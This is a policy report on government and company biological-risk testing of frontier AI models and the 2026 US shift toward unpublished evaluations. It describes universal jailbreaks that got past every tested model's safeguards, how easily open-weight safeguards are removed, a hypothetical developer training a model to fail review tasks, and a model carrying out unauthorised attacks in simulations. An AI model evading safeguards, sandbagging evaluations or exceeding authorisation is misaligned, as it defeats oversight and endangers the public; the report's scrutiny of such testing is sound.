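After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model for greater sensitivity. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 novices would succeed without AI, about 14 would succeed with it, though the true number could plausibly be between 7 and 26.

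The trial makes it unlikely that models from mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virus builders within eight weeks. It can't rule out a modest effect, which might still matter if many people tried. It also has little bearing on people with training. Unlike a real attacker, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into a single project. The researchers advised against using the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because later models and better tools might help more.

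The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. The companies would presumably have welcomed a finding of no uplift. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. This limited the room for bias in the main results.

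The trial provides less evidence about o1 than US AISI would have wanted. Participants mostly used newer models, so the absence of a large effect is mildly reassuring about o1. But nobody has published a trial of this kind on o1, so readers still have to infer its effect from other models.

### OpenAI's own biological tests

The system card came out on the day of o1's release. In its one sentence on the government tests, OpenAI wrote that the two institutes had conducted them and that they were "not included in this report". The institutes had already shared their initial findings with the company, so leaving them out was a choice, though OpenAI didn't say in the card who made it. Like Anthropic's statements about its own models, the sentence shows only that the tests took place.

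OpenAI reported much more about its own tests. It rated o1 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological threats, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Under its policy, the company could not release a model that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, so it had a strong commercial interest in not rating o1 any higher.

OpenAI gave the rating because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also stated that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on skills that a model can't replace. None of the ten tests in the card put a non-expert in a laboratory, so OpenAI had argued for this claim but not tested it directly. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave the claim some support.

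Several of the tests covered the subject that the joint report left out. In one, 46 biology experts compared o1's answers to detailed questions about biological threats with the best answers that other experts with internet access had written in an earlier test. OpenAI used a version of o1 without safety training to see what the model could do when it didn't refuse. The judges preferred the model's answer 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% of the time for how easy the procedure would be to carry out.

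In another test, six biologists worked on such questions for a week with o1's help. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it was significantly helpful for finding information they wouldn't have found online. The biologists also caught it inventing details. Outside specialists tried to get its help designing new chemical and biological weapons, and rated 22 of 34 scenarios as medium risk, 12 as low and none as high. They found that o1 was good at summarising published work but added little to the design of new threats that would work.

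Other results were less striking. On a published set of questions about fixing laboratory protocols, o1 scored 33–34%, against an expert average of 38.4%. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is rarely written down, it beat the median expert, who scored 57%, but not the experts' combined answers, which scored 80%. It also failed every time it tried to order DNA online.

One of OpenAI's tests provides a direct check on a US AISI result. OpenAI removed the answer options from the same 108 ProtocolQA questions and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set a new human baseline. All the models scored below both the median scientist (42%) and the scientists' combined answer (57%). US AISI had also found o1 weaker than experts on these questions, in the easier multiple-choice format. This is the best-supported biological finding about o1 in either document, because two organisations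 reached it using different methods and different human baselines.

On the web version of the card, OpenAI (2024) adds that it ran the tests behind its risk rating on a near-final version of o1. It judged that the later changes were small enough for the results to remain valid. The institutes also tested a pre-release version, but it is unclear from the documents whether it was the same one.

A reader needs both documents, because they overlap so little. Only the institutes' report and its web summary include:

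- o1's scores on the sequence and cloning questions, with and without tools
- the effect of repeated attempts and of removing the options on those questions
- biology results for Anthropic's models on the same questions
- the fact that experts from two other US agencies had helped
- US AISI's statement that it could not translate the scores into real-world risk

Only OpenAI's system card includes:

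- a risk rating, with the reasoning behind it
- results on questions about making biological weapons
- biologists' judgements of o1's answers, and their experience of working with it
- specialists' ratings of its help with designing new weapons
- the observation that versions with safety training consistently refused to answer at certain stages of the weapons questions

Neither includes the British results or any government opinion on whether "medium" was the right rating.

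### Checking the summaries

The December web summary contains even less about biology than the November one. It reports only that o1 was generally comparable to the best reference models and that tools improved its performance. It drops the November summary's comparison with human experts and omits the majority vote and the free-response test. A reader would not learn that o1 had reached expert level on anything, or that US AISI was unsure what the model's scores meant for risk.

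Summaries can also contain errors, and a reader can partly check one in the hacking results. UK AISI gave o1 a set of tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. According to the web summary, o1 solved 36% of them and the best reference model solved 46%. The summary at the start of the technical report's hacking chapter lists 46% for both, which would mean that o1 equaled the best reference model instead of trailing it.

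UK AISI's detailed results, later in the same chapter, match the web summary, with o1 at 36% and the upgraded Sonnet at 46%. The mistake is therefore probably in the chapter's opening summary, where someone perhaps typed the reference model's score twice.

Even the detailed figure of 36% doesn't match the task count. UK AISI counted 13 apprentice-level tasks, and the score is the share of them that a model solved. Four out of 13 is 31% and five is 38%, so no whole number of tasks gives 36%. Five out of 14 does, and the November report had 14 tasks at this level, so the figure may be based on the earlier count. It may instead have been copied by mistake from a narrower category, finding security flaws, where o1 also scored 36%. The chapter also reports a score of 60% on a group of three tasks, which is impossible by the same definition. UK AISI published a bar chart of these results but no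 task-by-task table that would resolve the discrepancies.

The error is small, since the two figures differ by about one task. Scores in this area also become outdated quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50% by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. But the error went unnoticed or uncorrected in an official report, and a reader could find it only because UK AISI printed its scores more than once. The biology chapter prints no overall scores for any of its question sets, so a similar error there would be much harder to catch.

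## What the British institute withheld and what it published instead

In both joint reports, UK AISI used the same single sentence to address its own biology results, saying it was not publishing them "at this time". The November report gives no reason alongside that sentence, and NIST's December web summary of the o1 test gives none either. The wording implies that the institute had findings and had not ruled out publishing them.

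UK AISI doesn't seem to have published its biological findings from either test since. Its index of blog posts runs to 26 October 2026, and no title there mentions those findings or a reason for withholding them. Over the same period, the institute published a good deal about AI and biology in other forms. These publications offer some clues about its reasons, and some of their results are more striking than anything in the joint reports.

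### Possible reasons for the silence

Biology is the only subject in either report without results from UK AISI. Both reports include the institute's results on hacking and software development, and the November report also includes its tests of Claude's safeguards. Any explanation for the missing biology results has to account for why the institute published the others.

The institute may have been worried about an information hazard, a risk created by publishing true information. Its publication policy already had exceptions for sensitive and national-security material. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that UK AISI staff handle information about how people could misuse AI systems and how to draw harmful abilities out of them, and that the institute shares it only with those who need it.

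Knowing that a model answered 60% of some biology questions correctly doesn't help anyone grow a virus, though. It might help someone choose which model to ask, but hacking scores would help in the same way, and UK AISI published those. So this explanation works only if the institute considered biology more dangerous than hacking. That would be a reasonable view, since nobody can recall a pathogen the way a company can patch a software flaw.

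A second possibility is that UK AISI wanted to protect its private test questions, since developers could train on leaked questions and make the test useless. The institute keeps its methods confidential for this kind of reason. But keeping the questions secret doesn't require withholding the score. Thirty-two of its 47 hacking challenges were also private, and US AISI and UK AISI still published the scores, along with short descriptions of several challenges.

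The companies' terms may also have played a part. UK AISI's policy restricts proprietary information, and the institute has never disclosed what, if anything, it agreed with Anthropic or OpenAI about publication. But both companies accepted the publication of hacking results, and Anthropic accepted a finding that users could get around its safeguards, so both would have had to object to biology in particular. The institute was also hesitant about sharing. In October 2024, it wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might concern national security, so it was unlikely to be ready to share them with the public.

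Finally, the results may have been too preliminary to publish. This explanation best fits the phrase "at this time", and some of the institute's biology methods were new and unreliable in late 2024. But US AISI and UK AISI also described all the findings they published in the o1 report as preliminary, and nearly two years is a long time for a result to remain preliminary.

Concern about information hazards is probably the best of the four explanations, because it's the only one that clearly accounts for the institute treating biology differently from hacking. It is still a guess, and a policy based on it could lead the institute to withhold a reassuring result as easily as a worrying one.

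### Five models named after colours

UK AISI had published some biological results before the joint reports. The most detailed came from tests it ran in April 2024 on five models already in public use. It published these results the following month in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), where it called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not identify them or their developers.

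The institute asked the models more than 600 private questions, written by experts, about basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with laboratory robots. Some imitated a beginner's questions and contained a misconception that the model had to notice, while others imitated an expert's and covered obscure topics. The models had to write out their answers, which avoids the main weakness of the multiple-choice questions in the joint reports.

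For comparison, experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same groups, with web access and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green did slightly worse, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. Purple did better than the experts on advanced questions that called for ideas for experiments. On the robot questions, models sometimes used commands that didn't exist.

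The comparison is fairly rough, even with 600 questions, because only two experts answered each basic biology question and another AI model marked the answers. That model almost never accepted an answer that human markers had judged wrong, but it often disagreed with them about which answers were partly right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI marker's agreement with the humans was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves.

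UK AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model, so each company knew which colour stood for its model. AISI published what its *Fourth progress report* called "headline results", and promised in the same report to share more about testing before release "in due course".

### A petunia test with named models

In December 2024, UK AISI did publish a biological result for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identifying the model by name. The result concerned a garden flower and appeared in *Long-Form Tasks*, a post by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink about a new testing method.

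The method is a cheaper substitute for an uplift study. Testers ask a model for complete instructions for a laboratory project that would take an expert several hours to plan. A second AI model marks the answer from 0 to 10 against an expert-written list of requirements, stopping at the first level where something is missing. Instructions that score below 5 lack an essential component and would fail. The second model marks each answer ten times, and the testers take the median. They also try asking the tested model follow-up questions, letting it search the web, and giving it a set of relevant scientific papers.

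In the published example, the model had to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good answer puts the gene in the plant's chloroplasts, which have their own DNA and don't pass it on through pollen. The AI marker judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from the upgraded Sonnet, which came second.

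Human experts then checked a small sample of the answers that had passed and marked down more than 70% of them. A common fault was that the model had not named the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene into the plant. If all the marked-down answers fell below the pass mark and the sample was representative, only about 26% of o1-preview's answers were feasible (30% of 86%). The true figure could be higher, because some marked-down answers may still have passed. Either way, the institute's marking was unreliable in the month of the second joint report, which is some evidence that its biology results weren't ready.

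The petunia result also rules out the explanation that UK AISI never attached a company's name to a biological result. Pencharz and colleagues mention other tasks the institute had developed, including one on recovering a respiratory virus from DNA, but they give no results for the virus task. One would expect an institute concerned about information hazards to publish the petunia result and no virus results, though a post about methods needed only one example.

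### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute published its fullest account of its biological testing a year later, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems and covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025, a period that includes the releases of both models from the joint reports.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models compared with experts | A model first beat the experts |
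|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher | Early 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting questions | 44% | Almost 90% higher | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Higher on some; no overall figure | Mid-2025 |

The percentages in the third column are relative to the experts' score. "60% higher" than 38% means a score of about 61% (38 × 1.6), and "almost 90% higher" than 44% means about 83%. The institute designed the questions to be difficult for people with PhDs, so the low scores don't mean the experts were poor scientists.

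By the middle of 2024, at least one model had beaten UK AISI's experts at troubleshooting experiments. In November, US AISI found that the upgraded Sonnet did much worse than US AISI's own experts at fixing laboratory protocols. The two institutes used different questions and different experts, so both results can be right. But the models of 2024 evidently did well on the British tests, so a British chapter in the joint reports might well have been less reassuring than the American one.

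UK AISI also reported on whole tasks. It first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024, and it had some of those protocols tested in a laboratory to check that they worked. Models were worse at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. They could find the right sequences in online databases without being told which ones to look for, but they struggled to design a whole plasmid and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

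The most important biological finding is a measurement of uplift, which neither joint report includes. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for people with AI models than for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the likelihood of success by a smaller factor. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, which means 54 out of 100 would succeed with AI, or 2.7 times as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* confused the two when it reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". The institute did not publish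 the two success rates, so outsiders can't calculate the real multiple.

Writing a protocol is also only part of the work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had to do the laboratory work themselves, and there was no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks with and without a model. UK AISI mentioned its own laboratory studies, in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help and those who used the model more did better. It gave no numbers and no comparison with people who had no model. The heavier users may have done better because they were more determined, so this is weak evidence of uplift.

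### Ten minutes and seven hours

Safeguards against biological misuse had improved, at least at some companies. UK AISI's staff looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different harmful requests. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to one model. For a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

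Both attacks eventually worked. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It also found large differences between companies, even among recent models, which it attributed mainly to how much effort each company had made. Models with downloadable weights were especially easy to attack, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't restore them.

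These findings would be useful to anyone deciding which company to trust, but UK AISI refers to the ten-minute model only as "Model A" and the seven-hour one as "Model B". It wrote that it does "not label specific models or companies" anywhere in its data.

None of the chemical or biological results can be confidently tied to a named model. The charts arrange models by release date, so a result from late October 2024 might belong to the upgraded Sonnet. But several companies released models at about the same time, and the institute plotted some models by the release date of an earlier version than the one it tested.

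### Named models in 2026, but for hacking

Since then, UK AISI has freely named models when reporting on hacking. In spring 2026, it published separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview got through one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed the second network before. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that the institute also named both models when it reported that they had exceeded its forecasts.

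Other posts on UK AISI's index also name the models. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which covered only hacking. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It had even named an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 in a November 2025 post about whether models behave as intended. The companies evidently don't insist on anonymity, so an agreement with them is a less likely explanation for the institute's silence on biology.

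No title on the index mentions a biological evaluation of a named frontier chatbot. The petunia result is still the closest thing to one. The institute's two most recent posts on chemistry and biology, both from 26 October 2026, are about specialised AI tools for biologists.

One of them accompanies *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited information in published research. The agents got the tools' training data and a fixed amount of time and computing power, but no internet access. They did well on some tools but did not clearly reproduce the most complex one. Some of their success may have come from memory, since their own training data could have included the original code. The result is a problem for developers who hope to prevent misuse of a dangerous tool by restricting access to it, because a description of the tool might be enough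 to copy part of it.

The other post concerns a safeguard for models that anyone can download. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of virus proteins but about as good with other proteins. Training them on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and even for the largest model this cost only about $80 in computing time.

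Here UK AISI published the name of the model, the biological ability, the safeguard and the resources needed to defeat it. The case is quite different from o1's, because ESM-2 is an open research model and o1 was a commercial chatbot tested before release. Still, it shows that the institute doesn't consider every detailed finding about AI and viruses too dangerous to publish.

### What the pooled results add and what they hide

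Pooled results have advantages over a report on one model. A report like the one on o1 compares a model with a few rivals at one moment. UK AISI asked similar questions of models from several years, so it could show when models overtook the experts and how quickly they were improving. No single test could have shown that the effort needed to break some safeguards rose about fortyfold in six months. Anonymity might also make companies more willing to take part, because a bad result doesn't embarrass any one company.

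But many of the charts show only the best score so far. If one company releases a model in October that scores 70%, and another releases one in December that scores 40%, the line stays at 70%. Readers learn what the strongest model could do, but not what a typical one could do, or whether the model they use was the strong one or the weak one.

Pooled results also arrive late. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out a year after o1, and by then companies had released several generations of newer models. UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog index listed no second edition by late October 2026.

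The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to strengthen transparency and build trust. It also says the institute uses its findings in its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. Those groups can presumably learn which model a result belongs to, at least in some cases, but the public can't, and so can't use the pooled results to check a company's claims about its own product.

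In the report's chemistry and biology chapter, UK AISI mentions that it also measures models against the companies' own risk thresholds, but it includes none of those assessments. Such assessments of the two models in the joint reports would be direct evidence on whether OpenAI was right to rate o1 a "medium" biological risk and whether Anthropic was right to keep the upgraded Sonnet at ASL-2.

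## Why the joint reports stopped while testing went on

UK AISI and its American counterpart do not appear to have published a third joint report on a model they tested before release. Their July 2026 joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came closest, but it covered only hacking. Testing continued, and by May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not been released to the public.

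Neither government seems to have announced an end to the joint reports or given a reason for it, so every explanation involves some guesswork, but dates can rule out some explanations. The first report came out four weeks after the model it covered, and the second thirteen days after. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so at that pace a joint report on it would have appeared by the end of March. Whatever stopped the reports must have begun by about then. A decision made in 2026 can therefore explain only why they did not resume.

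"Stopped" may also be too strong a word. Two reports make a short series, and neither institute had promised a third.

### A new president and a new name

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 33 days after the o1 report. That day he revoked the executive order that US AISI had been created to support, and three days later he signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. US AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The press reported in February that NIST was preparing to lay off hundreds of recent hires and that US AISI would probably lose staff too.

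All of this happened before a third report was due. There is no public evidence that anyone told US AISI to stop publishing at this point. But it is hard to imagine the new administration asking for another report like the November one, in which US AISI and a foreign government tested an American company's product and publicly reported that users could get around its safeguards.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was to be the industry's main contact in government, test models for national-security risks, and compare American AI with that of rival countries. The Commerce Department's description of the new mission listed biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons among the risks to test for, so the new mandate can't on its own explain why American biology results stopped appearing publicly.

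The institute also had more help with biology than before. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced TRAINS on 20 November 2024, one day after the first joint report. The group brings together experts from across the government to test AI models for national-security risks, including chemical and biological ones. Its founding members included the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, the two agencies that helped with the biology tests on o1 a month later, so their help probably came through TRAINS. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

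The announcement describes joint risk assessments and exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. It doesn't mention public reports.

### Chinese models, tested in public

CAISI did publish some evaluations, but of Chinese models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites two, dated September 2025 and May 2026, both of DeepSeek models. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship.

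None of that evaluation's headline findings concerned biological risk. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, credits CAISI's work with showing how capable the Chinese models were compared with American ones and with exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's, but he mentions no biological finding. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported no biological finding either. This is a pity, because DeepSeek's models can be downloaded, so it is more important to know their biological capability than that of a chatbot whose developer can still block requests.

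CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show that it had the staff to write public reports and permission to publish them, at least until June 2026. The administration had called for such published evaluations in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and CAISI needed nobody's consent because the models were already public. A report on an unreleased American model had none of these advantages.

### The agreements of May 2026

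On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. One cause was officials' alarm that spring at the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The day before the announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

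NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to fit its new instructions. It doesn't name the partners, but they are presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the August 2024 memoranda. The new terms are not public.

The figure of more than 40 evaluations comes from the same announcement. It may include tests after release and "other research" as well as tests before release, since the preceding sentence mentions all three. Several evaluations could also concern the same model. If the count goes back to August 2024, it averages about two a month. On any reading, the two joint reports cover a small part of the work.

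The unpublished tests were probably more thorough than the published ones. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff can ask questions based on secret knowledge of weapons. If CAISI has since asked the weapons questions missing from the 2024 reports, it would have done so in those settings.

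The announcement doesn't say whether CAISI will publish any results. It gives the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products, and making sure the government understands what AI can do. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, spoke of working "in the public interest", but that doesn't commit CAISI to publishing anything. The announcement of the 2024 memoranda didn't mention publication either, and two reports followed within four months, so the omission in 2026 by itself is very weak evidence about whether CAISI will publish.

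### An executive order about hacking

Four weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by promising not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to license AI models or require approval for them. Companies take part voluntarily.

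The process has roughly four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model has reached it.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

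An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted, a modest role for the department that houses CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit.

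Biology seems to have no part in this process. Senator Budd's office, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) all describe a process for measuring hacking ability, and none mentions a biological test. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at biology would count as a covered frontier model, while a model with the reverse strengths would not. In practice a very capable model tends to be good at both, so the process would probably catch most models that matter for biology, but it would select them for their hacking ability and would not measure their biological risk.

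CAISI could still test the second model under its own agreements, but the public would be unlikely to hear about the tests because of an instruction that became known a week after the order.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials and says CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

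This is the only known instruction that directly explains a lack of public reports, and the only step in the sequence that anyone has linked to biology. According to Gizmodo, it came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. That concern does not show that CAISI had found something alarming about biology.

Bureaucratic rivalry may also explain why the reports stopped. Some officials believed that the executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. People who had just won control of AI testing might want to silence a rival unit whatever its reports contained. The White House responded to the Journal with a general statement that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

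On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He agreed with the effort to secure critical systems, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The request is hard to dismiss as partisan, because Budd is a senator from the president's party.

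The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared the following month, so either officials made an exception or the pause was looser than the Journal's sources had suggested. An exception would make sense, because the assessment covered a Chinese model and didn't embarrass any American company. But the pause doesn't seem to have ended. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

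### A framework that the public can't read

The order also called for a framework for how companies would share their models with the government. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the testing metrics were also secret. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

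Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies had seen the framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. If the review rules are secret, companies that know them can plan their releases around them while smaller rivals have to guess.

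*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies. The government quickly responded with 132 pages of almost entirely blacked-out text. The first page showed that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions, but the rest revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September about further documents, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

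In 2024, US AISI described its biology tests in enough detail for a sceptical reader with some money to repeat them. Under the 2026 framework, that reader can't find out which tests exist, and so can't confirm that biology is missing from them.

### The dispute over British access

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

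The first reason makes sense for hacking. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs American banks and hospitals, officials would want to fix those flaws before more people get the model. That reason makes much less sense for biology, where there is no patch to install. The second reason would apply to any test.

Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies reportedly raised no objection.

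The order of events is unclear. Kommersant reports that Anthropic restricted British access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the White House made its request. But the restriction had been reported earlier in September, and when the request became public on 25 September, Kelly counted two times in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Either the White House made its request before anyone reported it, or Anthropic first withheld a model for its own reasons. Knowing which would help show how much the companies' own wishes influence what governments can test.

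On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allowed them to give access but didn't require it, so British access once more depended on each company's goodwill.

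While it lasted, the request would have made a joint report on a new model almost impossible. Both 2024 reports relied on the two institutes testing the same model in the same weeks. If the Americans take 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, the British have no time to test the model before release.

The episode is also decent evidence that British testing had continued since 2024, because asking companies to stop handing over models would have made little sense if they had already stopped.

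### Three directors and $10 million

Meanwhile, the American institute had become unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Fall replaced him and resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the institute's acting director. By October the institute had its third name in two years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

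That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross already had a say in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

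In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

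Both sides could be right. A better-funded center under White House control might run better tests and have less freedom to talk about them.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The administration has said little publicly to defend its secrecy, but there are good reasons for it. Suppose the government has 100 hacking tasks and reviews any model that solves 70. A developer who knew this could train a model that solves 74 to fail five of them and avoid the review. Criminals could also use published results to choose a model. And some of the tests involve unreleased models, whose abilities are trade secrets.

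The case for withholding results is probably strongest for biology, because an official who explains exactly which step towards a weapon a model can help with reveals part of how to make one. UK AISI was silent on biology in 2024, so withholding isn't peculiar to the Trump administration.

Critics reply that secrecy leaves nobody to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so the public has to rely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The mismatched hacking scores in the o1 report are a reason to be wary of relying on that faith.

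The federation proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified standards. They have the necessary clearances and take no money from AI developers. Their independent opinion would be worth having even if it stayed secret, although getting it would add time and cost, and the public would have to take another statement on trust.

The Brennan Center doubts that the agencies can do the job. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the Treasury has little expertise outside bank security. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to powerful officials and companies are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes.

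The two sides are largely arguing about different information. The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to test questions, exact thresholds and detailed answers about weapons. Critics mostly want the rules of the process, the criteria for taking part, and findings that are safe to share. US AISI managed to publish this kind of information in both of the 2024 reports. The national security concerns that justify leaving some details out are therefore a poor reason to publish no report at all.

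### Which explanations fit the dates

| Explanation | When it took effect | Why the reports stopped | Why they did not resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed mandate | January 2025 | Plausible | Plausible |
| Limited staff | Early 2025 | Plausible in part | Weak |
| Company consent | Always needed | Possible | Plausible |
| National-security secrecy | Explicit from June 2026 | Weak | Strong |
| More hazardous findings | Gradually, from 2024 | Weak | Possible for biology |
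| Turn towards hacking | Spring 2026 | Ruled out | Plausible in part |

Only the pause of June 2026 rests on a reported instruction. Everything in the column on why the reports stopped is inference.

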